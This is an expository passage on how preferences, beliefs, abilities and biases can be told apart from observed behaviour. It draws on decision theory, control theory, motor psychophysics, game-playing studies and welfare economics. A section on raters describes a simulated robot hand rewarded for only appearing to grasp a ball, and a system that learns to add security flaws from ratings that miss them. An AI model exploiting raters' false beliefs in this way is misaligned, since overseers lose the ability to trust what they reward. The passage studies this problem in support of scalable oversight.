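Influence can help because a rescaling must then fit more than one set of beliefs. Suppose the man thinks that a better surgeon would raise his wife's chance of survival from 50 to 60 per cent. If the observer multiplies his probability of survival by $c$ and his probability of death by $d$, the results must add up to one for both surgeons, so $0.5c + 0.5d = 1$ and $0.6c + 0.4d = 1$. The only solution is $c = d = 1$, which leaves his beliefs unchanged. The same reasoning works for any two different chances of survival, but not for the weather, which the woman can't influence. The reasoning still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

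### Being representable and being so

Even if outcomes have the same value in every state, the theorem gives a unique answer only among representations in which the agent maximises expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that being able to represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic doesn't show that it is one.

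In their main example, Sherlock Holmes starts out as an expected utility maximiser. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences, meaning what he is disposed to do, stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, yet he acts to keep her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and utilities, because his behaviour hasn't changed.

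This is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's compatible pairs, with Moriarty's values as the reward and a very strange planner. Perhaps a law of psychology rules out such a mind, but Meacham and Weisberg reply that this law would be a further assumption, which the theorem does not include. If the assumption is empirical, it has to fit the evidence, and people do not behave like expected utility maximisers. They knowingly act against their own interest, and many would leave the room to avoid brushing a cockroach off a desk, although they know it is harmless. If the assumption isn't empirical, it amounts to defining "belief" and "utility" as whatever the theorem yields, which Meacham and Weisberg consider uninteresting. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise observes that these theorems give no indication that the constructed probabilities match the agent's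 degrees of belief.

Lyle Zynda had already shown, in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000), that an agent's degrees of belief need not even be probabilities. If each probability $p$ is replaced by $9p + 1$, degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. A 20 per cent chance of rain becomes 2.8 and an 80 per cent chance of dry weather becomes 8.2. These add up to 11, although certainty is only 10, so they break the rules of probability. But suppose the agent also subtracts 1 from each degree before multiplying it by the utility. If a soaking has a utility of −10 and carrying the umbrella −2, going without the umbrella scores 1.8 × (−10) = −18 and taking it scores 1.8 × (−2) + 7.2 × (−2) = −18. The woman is indifferent, as before, and every other choice is also unchanged.

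Zynda's example is less troubling for a helper than for a philosopher of mind. The new degrees of belief change the scale, much like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a helper who converted them consistently would still know when to bring the umbrella. But a helper who met Holmes after his injury would badly misjudge what he wanted.

### A controller with a mistaken model

Beliefs about how the world works cause the same trouble as beliefs about the weather. In the one-variable version of Kalman's problem, the ratio of the cost of error to the cost of effort came out as $k^2 - 2ak$. That formula assumes that the controller knows $a$, the number that describes what the machine does unattended. If it chose its gain $k$ using some other value $\hat{a}$, the ratio becomes

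$$\frac{q}{r} = k^2 - 2\hat{a}k.$$

Suppose the true $a$ is 1 and $k = 3$, so the correction is $-3x$ in each of the following cases. If the controller knows the true $a$, the ratio is 3, as before. If it believes that $a$ is 0.5, the ratio is 9 − 3 = 6, so it gives twice as much weight to being off target as the observer would think. If it believes that $a$ is 1.5, the ratio is zero, and its only goal is to save effort while keeping the machine stable.

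Mistaken beliefs also weaken Kalman's test of rationality. The controller with $k = 1.5$ and $a = 1$ failed it, but if that controller believes $a$ is 0.5, its ratio is 2.25 − 1.5 = 0.75 and its gain is optimal given that belief. A false belief can therefore explain a failed test, as can poor optimisation or an unusual cost.

The accounts predict different behaviour if the controller learns that $a = 1$. A controller with a ratio of 3 then keeps its gain at 3, while one with a ratio of 6 raises it to $1 + \sqrt{7}$, or about 3.65. An engineer who corrected the controller's model without knowing the costs could not predict which would happen. A controller that monitors the results of its own corrections might also detect its mistake, since its model predicts that an error will shrink at a rate of 2.5 and the actual rate is 2. Persistent false beliefs are therefore more plausible where the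 agent gets little feedback.

### When the aim is known

If values and beliefs together explain a choice, an observer who already knows the values can infer the beliefs from the choice. Sport is a good place to try this, because hardly anyone doubts that a professional player wants to win.

Suppose a tennis player sends 73 per cent of his serves wide and 27 per cent down the middle. Under the Boltzmann model, the difference in value between the two is $\log(73/27)/\beta$, or about $1/\beta$. Since the reward is winning the point, this is the difference between his estimates of each serve's chance of winning. With $\beta = 20$, he believes that a wide serve is about 5 percentage points more likely to win. If match records show that serves down the middle win more often, his belief is mistaken.

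In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson and colleagues (2025) use the known aim of winning to study what professional servers believe about their chances. They also calculate the best way to serve and find that most of the elite players in their data could have won more often by serving in different directions. The aim is unusually certain here, but the inferred beliefs still depend on the rest of the assumed planner. If $\beta$ were 10 in the example, the same serves would imply a believed advantage of 10 points instead of 5. A player might also serve wide out of habit or to spare a sore shoulder, and the method would wrongly attribute the serve to a belief about winning.

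### Perceptual uncertainty and the cost of movement

Researchers who study human movement rarely know a person's beliefs or values completely. Suppose someone slides a puck towards a target 10 metres away and it regularly stops at 9. The person may misjudge the distance because they expect targets to be nearer, or they may judge it correctly but slide the puck short to save effort. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, examine how prior beliefs and costs can be confused in this way. Their model agent combines a noisy observation with its expectations, allows for the variability of its own movements, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. Inferring the model's parameters from behaviour normally means solving the agent's decision problem again for every setting of those parameters, so they trained a neural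 network to supply the solutions. Training took ten minutes, and the method could then draw 20,000 samples of possible parameter values for a typical set of 60 trials in ten seconds. They applied it to human data from three tasks.

Speed lets researchers find every combination of belief and cost that fits the behaviour, instead of one best guess. If the combinations vary too much, a better experiment may narrow them down. Suppose the person with the puck expects targets at about 5 metres, sees this one, at 10 metres, through a haze, and gives their expectation a weight of 0.2. They would estimate the distance as 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 metres. In clear air they would rely on their eyes and reach 10, whereas someone saving effort would still stop at 9. This test assumes that people weigh evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

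Sequences of movements add a further complication because an agent may move to see better. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, simulated an agent that has to reach a target in a room with a light on one side. The agent perceives its own position less accurately the further it is from the light. It goes towards the light to find out where it is and then heads for the target, but an observer could equally conclude that it likes the light.

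Their method represents both possibilities as parameters, $\sigma$ for how quickly perception worsens away from the light and $c$ for the penalty on being away from it. They simulated 100 journeys with $\sigma = 0.2$ and $c = 0$, so the agent had no preference for light. The method, which tracks what the agent could have believed at each moment, recovered values close to the true ones. A standard method without a model of the agent's perception also found the target, but attributed the detour to a desire to be on that side of the room.

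Larger tests covered four other simulated tasks, with 100 parameter settings per task and 50 movements per setting. The methods had to estimate two costs and two kinds of noise. The table gives the median error as a fraction of the true value.

| Simulated task | With a model of perception | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
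| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The improvement is large, but the simulated agents had the kind of planner that the method assumes. These figures show that the split is possible when the observer knows the form of the noise, the costs and the planning, and only has to estimate the parameters. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) had already adapted the approach to the noise in human movement, which is known to depend on the size of the signals involved.

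Real people provide a harder test when there is a separate measurement for comparison. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, reanalysed three experiments in which people followed a randomly moving target with a cursor. They fitted four models, each more general than the last. The first, a Kalman filter, estimates the target's position from noisy observations and treats the cursor as a direct record of that estimate. The second adds the person's uncertainty about the cursor and unsteadiness in moving it. The third also penalises effort, which makes the cursor lag behind the target. The fourth also allows the person to have a wrong belief about how the target moves. Someone who thinks it has momentum will overshoot and have to correct.

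In one experiment, the participants had also done a conventional test of vision, choosing between two brief displays. If both tests measured the same perceptual uncertainty, the ratio between their results would be 1. *Correction* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2024) gives ratios of 3.46 for the Kalman filter and 2.39 for the most general model on the five displays with higher contrast, and 5.87 and 4.40 on the display with the lowest contrast. The figures first published for the five higher-contrast displays were 1.73 and 1.20, which looked like near agreement, but the program had multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$ where it should have divided.

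The conclusion that costs and beliefs improve the analysis still holds, because the gap shrinks by about a third even at higher contrast and the models that include them fit the tracking data better. But the estimate remains more than twice the conventional one. Either the tasks make different demands on perception, or the model's measure of poor eyesight still includes something else. The inferred costs of effort had no comparable check, because nobody has independently measured the cost of each movement to a person.

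### Raters who see only part of what happened

AI developers often train systems on people's ratings of what the systems do. A rating depends on what the person values and on what they believe the system did. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped in front of the ball, and some viewers mistook this for a grasp and rewarded it. They valued grasping, but a system that inferred their values from the ratings alone would learn that they valued holding a hand in front of a ball.

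Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit the rating to what the person believed had happened. They describe an outcome by its features. Let $\lambda_i$ be how much of feature $i$ an outcome really has, $\epsilon_i$ how much the rater believes it has, and $R_i$ how much the rater values that feature. Then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i, \qquad \text{rating} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i.$$

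If the observer knows what the rater believes about each output, each rating gives one equation for the rater's unknown values. An earlier version of the approach represented beliefs as probabilities over everything the system might have done. Lang and Forré think features are more realistic, because nobody forms such detailed beliefs about whole sequences of events.

In one of their examples, a person rates computer programs for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether they work. The features below come from that example, and the ratings assume that the person values security flaws at −5, syntax errors at −4, simplicity at 1 and working at 2.

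| Program | Flaw, as believed | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Works | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −8 |
| D | 0 (really 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

Program D has a security flaw that the person overlooks. Suppose the observer has ratings only for A to D. An observer who knows about the flaw but ignores the person's beliefs will find that working code is worth 2 and that D, flaw included, is also worth 2, and will conclude that the person doesn't mind security flaws. An observer who knows what the person believes avoids this mistake but learns nothing about how the person values flaws, because the person never believed any of these programs had one. Any value for flaws fits the ratings, including a positive one, and a system trained on a positive value would add flaws on purpose.

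Adding program E removes the ambiguity. The person notices E's flaw and believes it is otherwise the same as D, so the drop from 2 to −3 shows that a flaw is worth −5. The observer can now work out that D is really worth −3, although the person gave it 2. Lang and Forré prove that the general condition for this to work is that combinations of the believed features can reproduce the true features of everything the system could do. The rater can be wrong about some outputs, but their beliefs must be varied enough. Knowledge about values can sometimes replace a missing rating. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, an observer who knows that a child likes scary stories exactly as much as she dislikes moral lessons needs ratings of three stories instead of four.

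All this depends on knowing the rater's features and beliefs, which are not given. Lang and Forré prove that a richer model of the rater is enough, provided it can express every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and still leaves no ambiguity about the rater's values. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which might contain human concepts in a form that a simple calculation could extract. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this proposal on human raters.

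An observer could not obtain the belief model from the ratings either. Lang and Forré describe a trivial model with a single feature, "goodness", which the person values at 1. Each rating is then the amount of goodness the person believes an output has, and any of these beliefs may be wrong. This model is consistent with any combination of ratings and true values. The low ratings for security flaws could therefore come from someone who does not object to flaws but mistakenly believes that flawed programs contain less goodness.

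## Separating limited capability and mistakes from preferences

A rater who knows which programs have security flaws may still give flawed and sound programs similar ratings. She may not mind flaws, or she may mind them a lot but be bad at using a rating scale. So even if we know her beliefs are correct, we can't infer her values from her ratings alone, because she may fail to act on what she knows.

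A man who lives beside a lake and never swims may be unable to swim, or he may hate cold water. Suppose a neighbour offers him £50 to swim to a buoy. If he does it, he can swim. If he refuses, he may be unable to swim, or he may dislike the water too much to do it for £50. Refusing a larger offer would leave both explanations possible, though his dislike would have to be stronger. An observer can therefore infer inability from his failure to swim only if they already know how much he wants to succeed.

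### Caring less and being less able

In the Boltzmann model, choices reveal only the product of $\beta$, which represents how able the agent is, and the difference in value between two options, which represents how much the agent cares. If a woman picks option A over option B 73 per cent of the time, the natural logarithm of the odds is about 1. Her choices fit a $\beta$ of 2 with a value difference of 0.5 just as well as a $\beta$ of 0.5 with a value difference of 2.

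| $\beta$ | Value of A minus value of B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She prefers A and is fairly reliable |
| 2 | 0.5 | She cares half as much and is twice as reliable |
| −1 | −1 | She prefers B and usually picks the wrong one |

The last row is a simple example of the negated pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Observers exclude it by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they want.

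If $\beta$ is positive and the same for all her choices, what remains is only a choice of units, and a helper needs nothing more. (A helper buying one lunch for two people does need more. If the other person picks B 95 per cent of the time, he may have the stronger preference or just the steadier hand.)

The ambiguity can lead to wrong decisions if reliability varies between situations. Suppose the woman picks the better of two lunches 88 per cent of the time and the better of two pension funds 73 per cent of the time. The product of $\beta$ and the difference in value between the options is then about 2 for the lunches and 1 for the funds. If $\beta$ is 1 for both choices, she cares half as much about the pension as about the lunch. If the difference in value is 2 for both, she cares equally about them, but her $\beta$ for pensions is 0.5. Her average loss from choosing a fund herself is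 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 if she cares equally and 0.27 if she cares half as much. An adviser whose help costs her the equivalent of 0.4 is therefore worth having only if she cares equally.

An observer can use money to compare how much she values the better lunch and the better pension. Suppose that taking £1 off the price of the worse option lowers the log-odds of her choosing the better one by 0.5 for lunches and by 0.25 for pensions. Both differences in quality are then worth £4 to her, and she is simply less reliable when choosing pensions. If £1 lowers the log-odds by 0.5 in both cases, the better pension is worth only £2 to her. But this calculation assumes that she is as reliable about price as about quality. Someone who understands prices easily but struggles with pension documents will respond strongly to the discount and weakly to the quality of the fund, and the observer will wrongly conclude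 that she cares little about her pension.

### How far ahead an agent plans

Reliability varies partly because some good options are hard to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent in a maze that goes to a blue star when it is the only star, and to an orange star when both are present. In another maze with both stars, the best route to the orange star is no longer than before but takes more searching to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. If the stars have different values, no reward function makes all three journeys optimal. The Boltzmann model can't explain the change either, because its probabilities depend on how good the orange route is, not on how hard it is to find. An agent that prefers orange but can look only a few steps ahead would make all three journeys. A helper who understood this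 could tell the agent to turn right at the start, instead of assuming that it prefers blue and bringing it the blue star.

Jacob and colleagues suppose that the agent runs a search it can stop at any point and still get an answer. The number of steps before it stops, $n$, is its budget. If $p(n)$ is the probability that the agent uses a budget of $n$, and $\pi_n$ is the policy that this much searching produces, then

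$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_n p(n)\,\pi_n(a \mid s; R).$$

The observer looks for the reward function $R$ and the probabilities $p(n)$ that best explain the recorded actions. A search of 20 steps also produces the answers for every smaller budget, so the observer does not need to run a separate search for each one.

Jacob and colleagues tested their method on five simulated agents with planning budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps, in mazes with five exits of different value. The method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves in new situations. A Boltzmann model predicted 20 per cent, and its estimates of $\beta$ did not differ significantly between the most short-sighted and most far-sighted agents. The test was easy because the agents searched exactly as the method assumed, yet more than half of the method's predictions were wrong, which Jacob and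 colleagues attributed to the inferred rewards. This is a problem for a helper, because the method got the values wrong even with the right kind of planner and nearly the right budgets.

Chess removes that difficulty, since players presumably want to win. Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about 6 million human moves to evaluate positions, then used 75,000 moves to infer the search length that best explained each group's play. The inferred length rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The best reason to believe the estimates is that a measure of thinking should follow this pattern. Predictive accuracy adds little support, since the model with inferred search lengths predicted 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for the best rival and 42.1 per cent for a model with no search.

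In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a simpler game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four squares by nine. Their model player scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and sometimes overlooks one. It then explores the most promising continuations, and its planning depth is the length of the best line it finds. They fitted the model to 30 people who played over five sessions. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. From the first session to the last, the players gained 90 points of Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players' scoring of positions got slightly worse.

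In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned further ahead when they had more time, but they did not play better. Based on the fitted model, they also seem to have overlooked more patterns when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled the benefit. An observer who measured ability only by results would have missed both changes.

Even when we know a player's aim, we can't always tell whether a mistake came from shallow search or a false belief. Suppose a chess player takes a pawn, worth 1, and her opponent replies by taking her knight, worth 3. She may have looked only one move ahead and seen a gain of 1. She may instead have looked two moves ahead, seen that she would lose the knight, and thought the attack she would get in return was worth 2.5, for a net gain of 0.5. If the attack is actually worth nothing, then in the second case she looked far enough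 ahead but had a false belief about chess. Jacob and colleagues give every player the same evaluation of positions, so their method would have to attribute this mistake to limited search or to chance.

Van Opheusden and colleagues estimate each player's evaluation separately and show that their method can distinguish planning depth from the weight a player gives to any pattern in the model. They acknowledge that nobody can rule out that players notice patterns missing from the model, though they have no evidence that adding some would change the main result. They also have evidence other than the moves. The amount of search in the fitted model correlates with how long people take to move (0.35), and the squares searched correlate with where people look (0.54). These correlations are moderate, but there would be no reason to expect them if players had merely misjudged the patterns.

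Estimates of planning depth depend on how depth is defined. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a puzzle in which people collect gems on a grid without crossing their own path, and counts depth as the number of gems in the current plan. A depth of five in that puzzle is hardly comparable to a depth of five in a board game. Van Opheusden and colleagues obtained depths of four to six moves, more than their players said they planned, and explain that their model's plan is firm only for the first few moves.

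Outside games, short-sighted planning can also look like a lack of concern for the future. One simple model of limited planning gives full weight to rewards in the next $n$ steps and none to later rewards. The same formula describes an agent that foresees everything but does not care what happens after step $n$. We can dismiss the idea that a chess player doesn't mind being checkmated in twelve moves, but a young man who pays nothing into a pension may plausibly either not think that far ahead or not care what happens then.

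### Thinking as a cost

Searching further takes time and effort, so stopping early need not be a mistake. Resource rationality is the theory that people make roughly the best use of their limited capacity to think, weighing the benefit of further thought against its cost. Suppose that $S$ measures how much is at stake in a choice, that $n$ minutes of thought leave an expected loss of $S/n$, and that each minute costs $c$. A resource-rational agent minimises

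$$\frac{S}{n} + cn, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \sqrt{S/c}.$$

With $S = 16$ and $c = 1$, she thinks for four minutes and accepts an expected loss of 4. An observer who ignores the cost of thinking will attribute that loss to irrationality. If the observer includes the cost, she has done as well as she could, and the observer will interpret her error as a preference for not thinking longer.

The problem with $\beta$ recurs here, because we can infer only the ratio of $S$ to $c$ from her thinking time. If she spends 2.8 minutes on another choice, she may care half as much about it ($S = 8$), or she may find it twice as tiring to think about ($c = 2$).

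People do seem to think more when it helps. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that chess players spend longer on positions where more thought is worth more. Jacob and colleagues found something similar in a game where one player describes a colour so that a partner can pick it out from three. In their fitted model, speakers considered how the partner might misunderstand them only in the hardest rounds, where the colours were most alike. These findings show that people's effort responds to its benefits, but not that people strike the best balance between the two.

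The theory can be proved wrong if the cost of thought is fixed. For example, someone who solves a puzzle less often when the prize doubles is not balancing the prize against a constant cost of thought. But if the observer can choose a different cost for every situation, any error can be explained as a preference, much as any controller is optimal under some reward function if reward functions are unrestricted. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a version in which biases are the best use of limited computation in some ancestral environment. This version could supply a prior over planners, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

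A helper needs to distinguish a person's preferences about how much to think from their preferences about results. Suppose a woman could save £6 by spending an hour comparing phone contracts. She may be right to sign the first one she sees, but she would still like the £6, and a machine that can compare the contracts in a second should get it for her. An observer who took her choice as fully rational and concluded that she prefers the more expensive contract would leave her worse off than one who called the choice a mistake.

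### Impatience

Hyperbolic discounting is a standard case where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A person who values a reward $D$ days away at its amount divided by $1 + D$ prefers 10 now to 15 tomorrow, which is worth only 7.5 to them. But the same person prefers 15 in 31 days (worth 0.47) to 10 in 30 days (worth 0.32). As with the earlier choice between \$100 and \$110, no constant discount factor fits both preferences.

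The two choices don't prove that she is impatient. Someone who doesn't discount at all would make the same choices if she thought that any postponed payment had a 40 per cent chance of never arriving. To her, 15 tomorrow is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9, so she takes 10 now. At the later dates both payments are postponed, so the 10 is worth 6 and the 15 is worth 9, and she waits for the 15. The reversal then comes from her belief about the payer.

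Even if the observer knows the discount curve, the person's behaviour depends on how she deals with her own changes of mind. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At either of the first two steps, she can go home instead for a reward of 0. At the start, she values the full plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once she has the membership, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

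| Type of agent | How it plans | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Keeps to the plan it made at the start | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naïve | Makes a new plan at each step and expects to keep it | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that it would go home | Goes home without buying |

All three agents have the same rewards and the same discount curve. An observer who saw only the sophisticated agent might well conclude that it has no interest in being fit. The agent also ranks the policies differently at the start than at the gym door, so there is no agreed best policy against which to define regret.

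Skalse and Abate then ask what an observer could learn from unlimited data. They add Boltzmann noise to the naïve and sophisticated agents and prove that behaviour determines the reward function up to a form of reward shaping, with one free number per state, much as it does for an agent with a constant discount factor. This is enough to predict the same agent in the same environment. But a helper might want to know what the person would do if she were more patient, which can't be inferred from behaviour. For any reward function, there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour in the impatient agent but has a different best policy for the patient one. Skalse and Abate prove this for nearly every environment in which episodes end, except when both agents discount the first step of delay equally.

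The gym example shows how this can happen. Suppose the observer knows that the woman is naïve and discounts by $1/(1+t)$ after $t$ steps. Each of these reward functions fits her behaviour.

| What she values | Buy | Exercise | Benefits | Advantage of buying | Advantage of exercising, once there | If she did not discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 | Buys and exercises |
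| Having a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Buys and goes home |

The advantages are the same in both rows, so the Boltzmann formula gives the same probabilities. A friend who made her go to the gym would be helping her in the row where she values being fit, but should leave her alone in the row where she likes owning the card and doesn't value the exercise.

The problem arises when we infer a reward function from someone with one attitude to delay and use it to predict what she would do with another. This isn't specific to hyperbolic discounting, because the theorem also covers two agents with different constant discount factors. A different environment could help. If someone offered the woman the benefits without the exercise, she would take them eagerly in one case and be indifferent in the other. Methods that estimate discounting and preferences together exist, but Skalse and Abate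 note that the papers presenting them do not establish how far the reward function is identifiable.

### Biases and tastes

A bias and a taste can have the same mathematical form. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe biases as changes to the standard calculation of how good a state is:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right).$$

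Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann average produces noisy choices. Distorting the probabilities $P$ produces optimism or an illusion of control, and lowering the discount factor $\gamma$ produces short-sightedness. Passing each reward $r$ through a function $f$ that makes losses count for more than gains produces loss aversion. The resulting agent is equivalent to a rational one whose rewards are $f(r)$.

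Suppose $f$ turns a gain of $r$ into $\log(1+r)$ and a loss of $r$ into $-2\log(1+r)$. A woman with this function refuses a coin toss that would win her £10 or lose her £8, because the gain counts for 2.4 and the loss for −4.4. If losing £8 matters less to her than winning £10, she is making a mistake, and a helper should accept the bet for her. But if losing money upsets her as much as the function implies, she is right to refuse. The formula and her behaviour are the same in both cases.

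Behaviour alone does not show that anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number in Armstrong's chocolate example, is a bias, although it seems a clearer case. Suppose a man bids £2 for a bar of chocolate after a wheel of fortune stops at 10, and £3 for the same bar after it stops at 80. On another day, without the wheel, he bids £2 for ordinary chocolate and £3 for a better one. Both the wheel and the quality of the chocolate affect his bids, but we call the first effect a bias and the second a preference because we assume that people care about how chocolate tastes and not about wheels of fortune. We cannot get this assumption from his bids, which would be the same if high numbers made him enjoy chocolate more.

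The wheel's effect can reasonably be called a bias. Anchoring also shifts people's estimates of facts, such as the population of a city, where taste isn't involved. A single theory about judgement covers all these cases, while a theory of tastes needs a separate odd taste for the chocolate and doesn't explain the city estimates. This makes anchoring the better explanation, but only for an observer who already thinks that people's tastes are fairly stable and their judgement is fallible.

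Intermediate cases are harder. The man might also pay more for the bar if it came in a gold wrapper, or if he had read about the farm where the cocoa grew. A helper who treats the wrapper's effect as a bias, like the wheel's, will save him money by buying plain bars, but the man will lose something he valued if he enjoyed unwrapping the gold foil. Even with the wheel, calling its effect a bias doesn't tell the helper what the chocolate is worth to him. The helper has no more reason to treat £2 as the true figure than £3, and the man may not have a true figure.

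### Two approaches from welfare economics

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a policy makes people better off. Their traditional answer is that people are better off with whatever they would choose, but this doesn't help if something irrelevant, such as the spin of a wheel of fortune, changes what they choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, still judge welfare by choice but draw fewer conclusions from it. They say $x$ is unambiguously chosen over $y$, written $xP^*y$, if, roughly, the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available.

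The impatient person chooses 15 over 10 if she decides a month ahead and 10 over 15 if she decides on the day. Neither is unambiguously chosen over the other, so the relation does not rank them. It does rank 15 today above 10 today, assuming that she always takes the larger sum. If the man with the chocolate never bids below £2 or above £3, the criterion implies that he should have the bar at £1.50 but not at £3.50, and it does not determine whether he should have it at £2.50.

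Bernheim and Rangel show that under weak assumptions the relation has no cycles. Suppose someone unambiguously chose $x$ over $y$, $y$ over $z$ and $z$ over $x$. Offered all three, she could not take $y$ because $x is available, $z$ because $y$ is, or $x$ because $z$ is, yet she must take something. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion can make finer distinctions without sometimes overruling what the person chooses. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim defends the approach because it avoids assumptions, which may be unverifiable, about people's underlying objectives and how these relate to their choices.

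A drawback of this caution is that consistent mistakes count as preferences. If the woman at lunch wrongly believes every day that the café is shut, she never goes there when she could have doughnuts, so she unambiguously chooses doughnuts over the lunch she would rather have. If she does go to the café on days when it puts up a sign, the observer can no longer rank either option above the other. To conclude that she prefers the café, the observer has to discard her choices on days without a sign as mistakes, and the approach is meant to avoid such judgements.

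In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) argue that choices alone cannot reveal welfare even if people are fully rational, because well-being can depend on the options a person turns down. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to a woman when there is no candy in the house. When there is candy, resisting it is unpleasant, so the apple is worth 3 and the candy 4. She eats the candy if it is there, but she would be better off without it in the house. Letting her decide in advance whether to keep candy in the house may not reveal this, because she might keep it to avoid admitting that she is weak, or because she wrongly expects to resist it. In simple settings, both explanations lead to the same choices as an ordinary liking for candy.

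Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, accept that some assumptions are unavoidable and try to choose good ones. In their proposal, the observer starts with a situation where a person's preferences are obvious and infers her beliefs from her bets. If these beliefs differ from the true probabilities, the observer looks for a general theory of the mistake, then uses that theory to infer the person's preferences in situations where they are less obvious.

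In Kőszegi and Rabin's 2007 example, a fair coin has just come up heads three times. A woman betting on the next toss picks "\$85 if heads, \$120 if tails" over "\$120 if heads, \$90 if tails". If she thought the coin was fair, she would be turning down an even chance of \$90 or \$120 for an even chance of \$85 or \$120. After three tails, she makes the mirror-image choice. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that her liking for money does not depend on how the coin lands, and conclude that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

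They then use the fallacy to learn what fruit she likes. After three heads, she prefers "4 apples if heads, 4 oranges if tails" to "5 oranges if heads, 5 apples if tails". She thinks tails is more likely, and she gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges if it comes up, so she must like oranges better. An observer who insisted that she was rational and simply enjoyed betting on tails after a run of heads could not draw this conclusion.

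The approach depends on how obvious the starting assumption is. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that it fails for an investor betting on the stock market, who will be poorer if the market falls and will then have more use for the money, which is the same problem as Aumann's example of the man whose wife is ill. They also describe a case in which someone is clearly making a mistake, but it is unclear what the mistake is. A pregnant woman wants and expects to give birth without an anaesthetic, but asks for one during labour. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide for a midwife, or she may still value a birth without drugs and be giving in to the pain, in which case her earlier choice is.

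Further evidence can sometimes favour one theory over the other. If people misjudge how they will feel in another state, what they want for a future date should depend on their state today. Weakness of will would not obviously cause this. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study by Louis Giordano and colleagues (2002) that asked long-term heroin users how much they would pay for a dose of a substitute drug at a set time in the future. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who needed one, although both groups were choosing for the same future situation. This supports the view that people underestimate cravings they are not feeling. It doesn't show which group's valuation was right, or that the woman in labour had made the same kind of mistake.

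Another option is to let people identify their own mistakes. *When Choices Are Mistakes* reports an experiment in which participants first picked the rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow. They then chose between lotteries and had a chance to reconsider any choices that broke those rules. Many changed their choices to follow the rules. This suggests that they regarded the original choices as errors, if we assume that revised choices are closer to what a person values. But someone might also revise a choice to look consistent.

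Bernheim and Rangel's approach leaves a helper without guidance in many of the cases where people most need help, while the guidance from Kőszegi and Rabin's approach depends on which theory of the mistake is right. I think both approaches make normative assumptions. The rule that a helper should never overrule a person's choice is a view about what serves her interests, and no record of her choices could support it.

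### Preferences and abilities of language models

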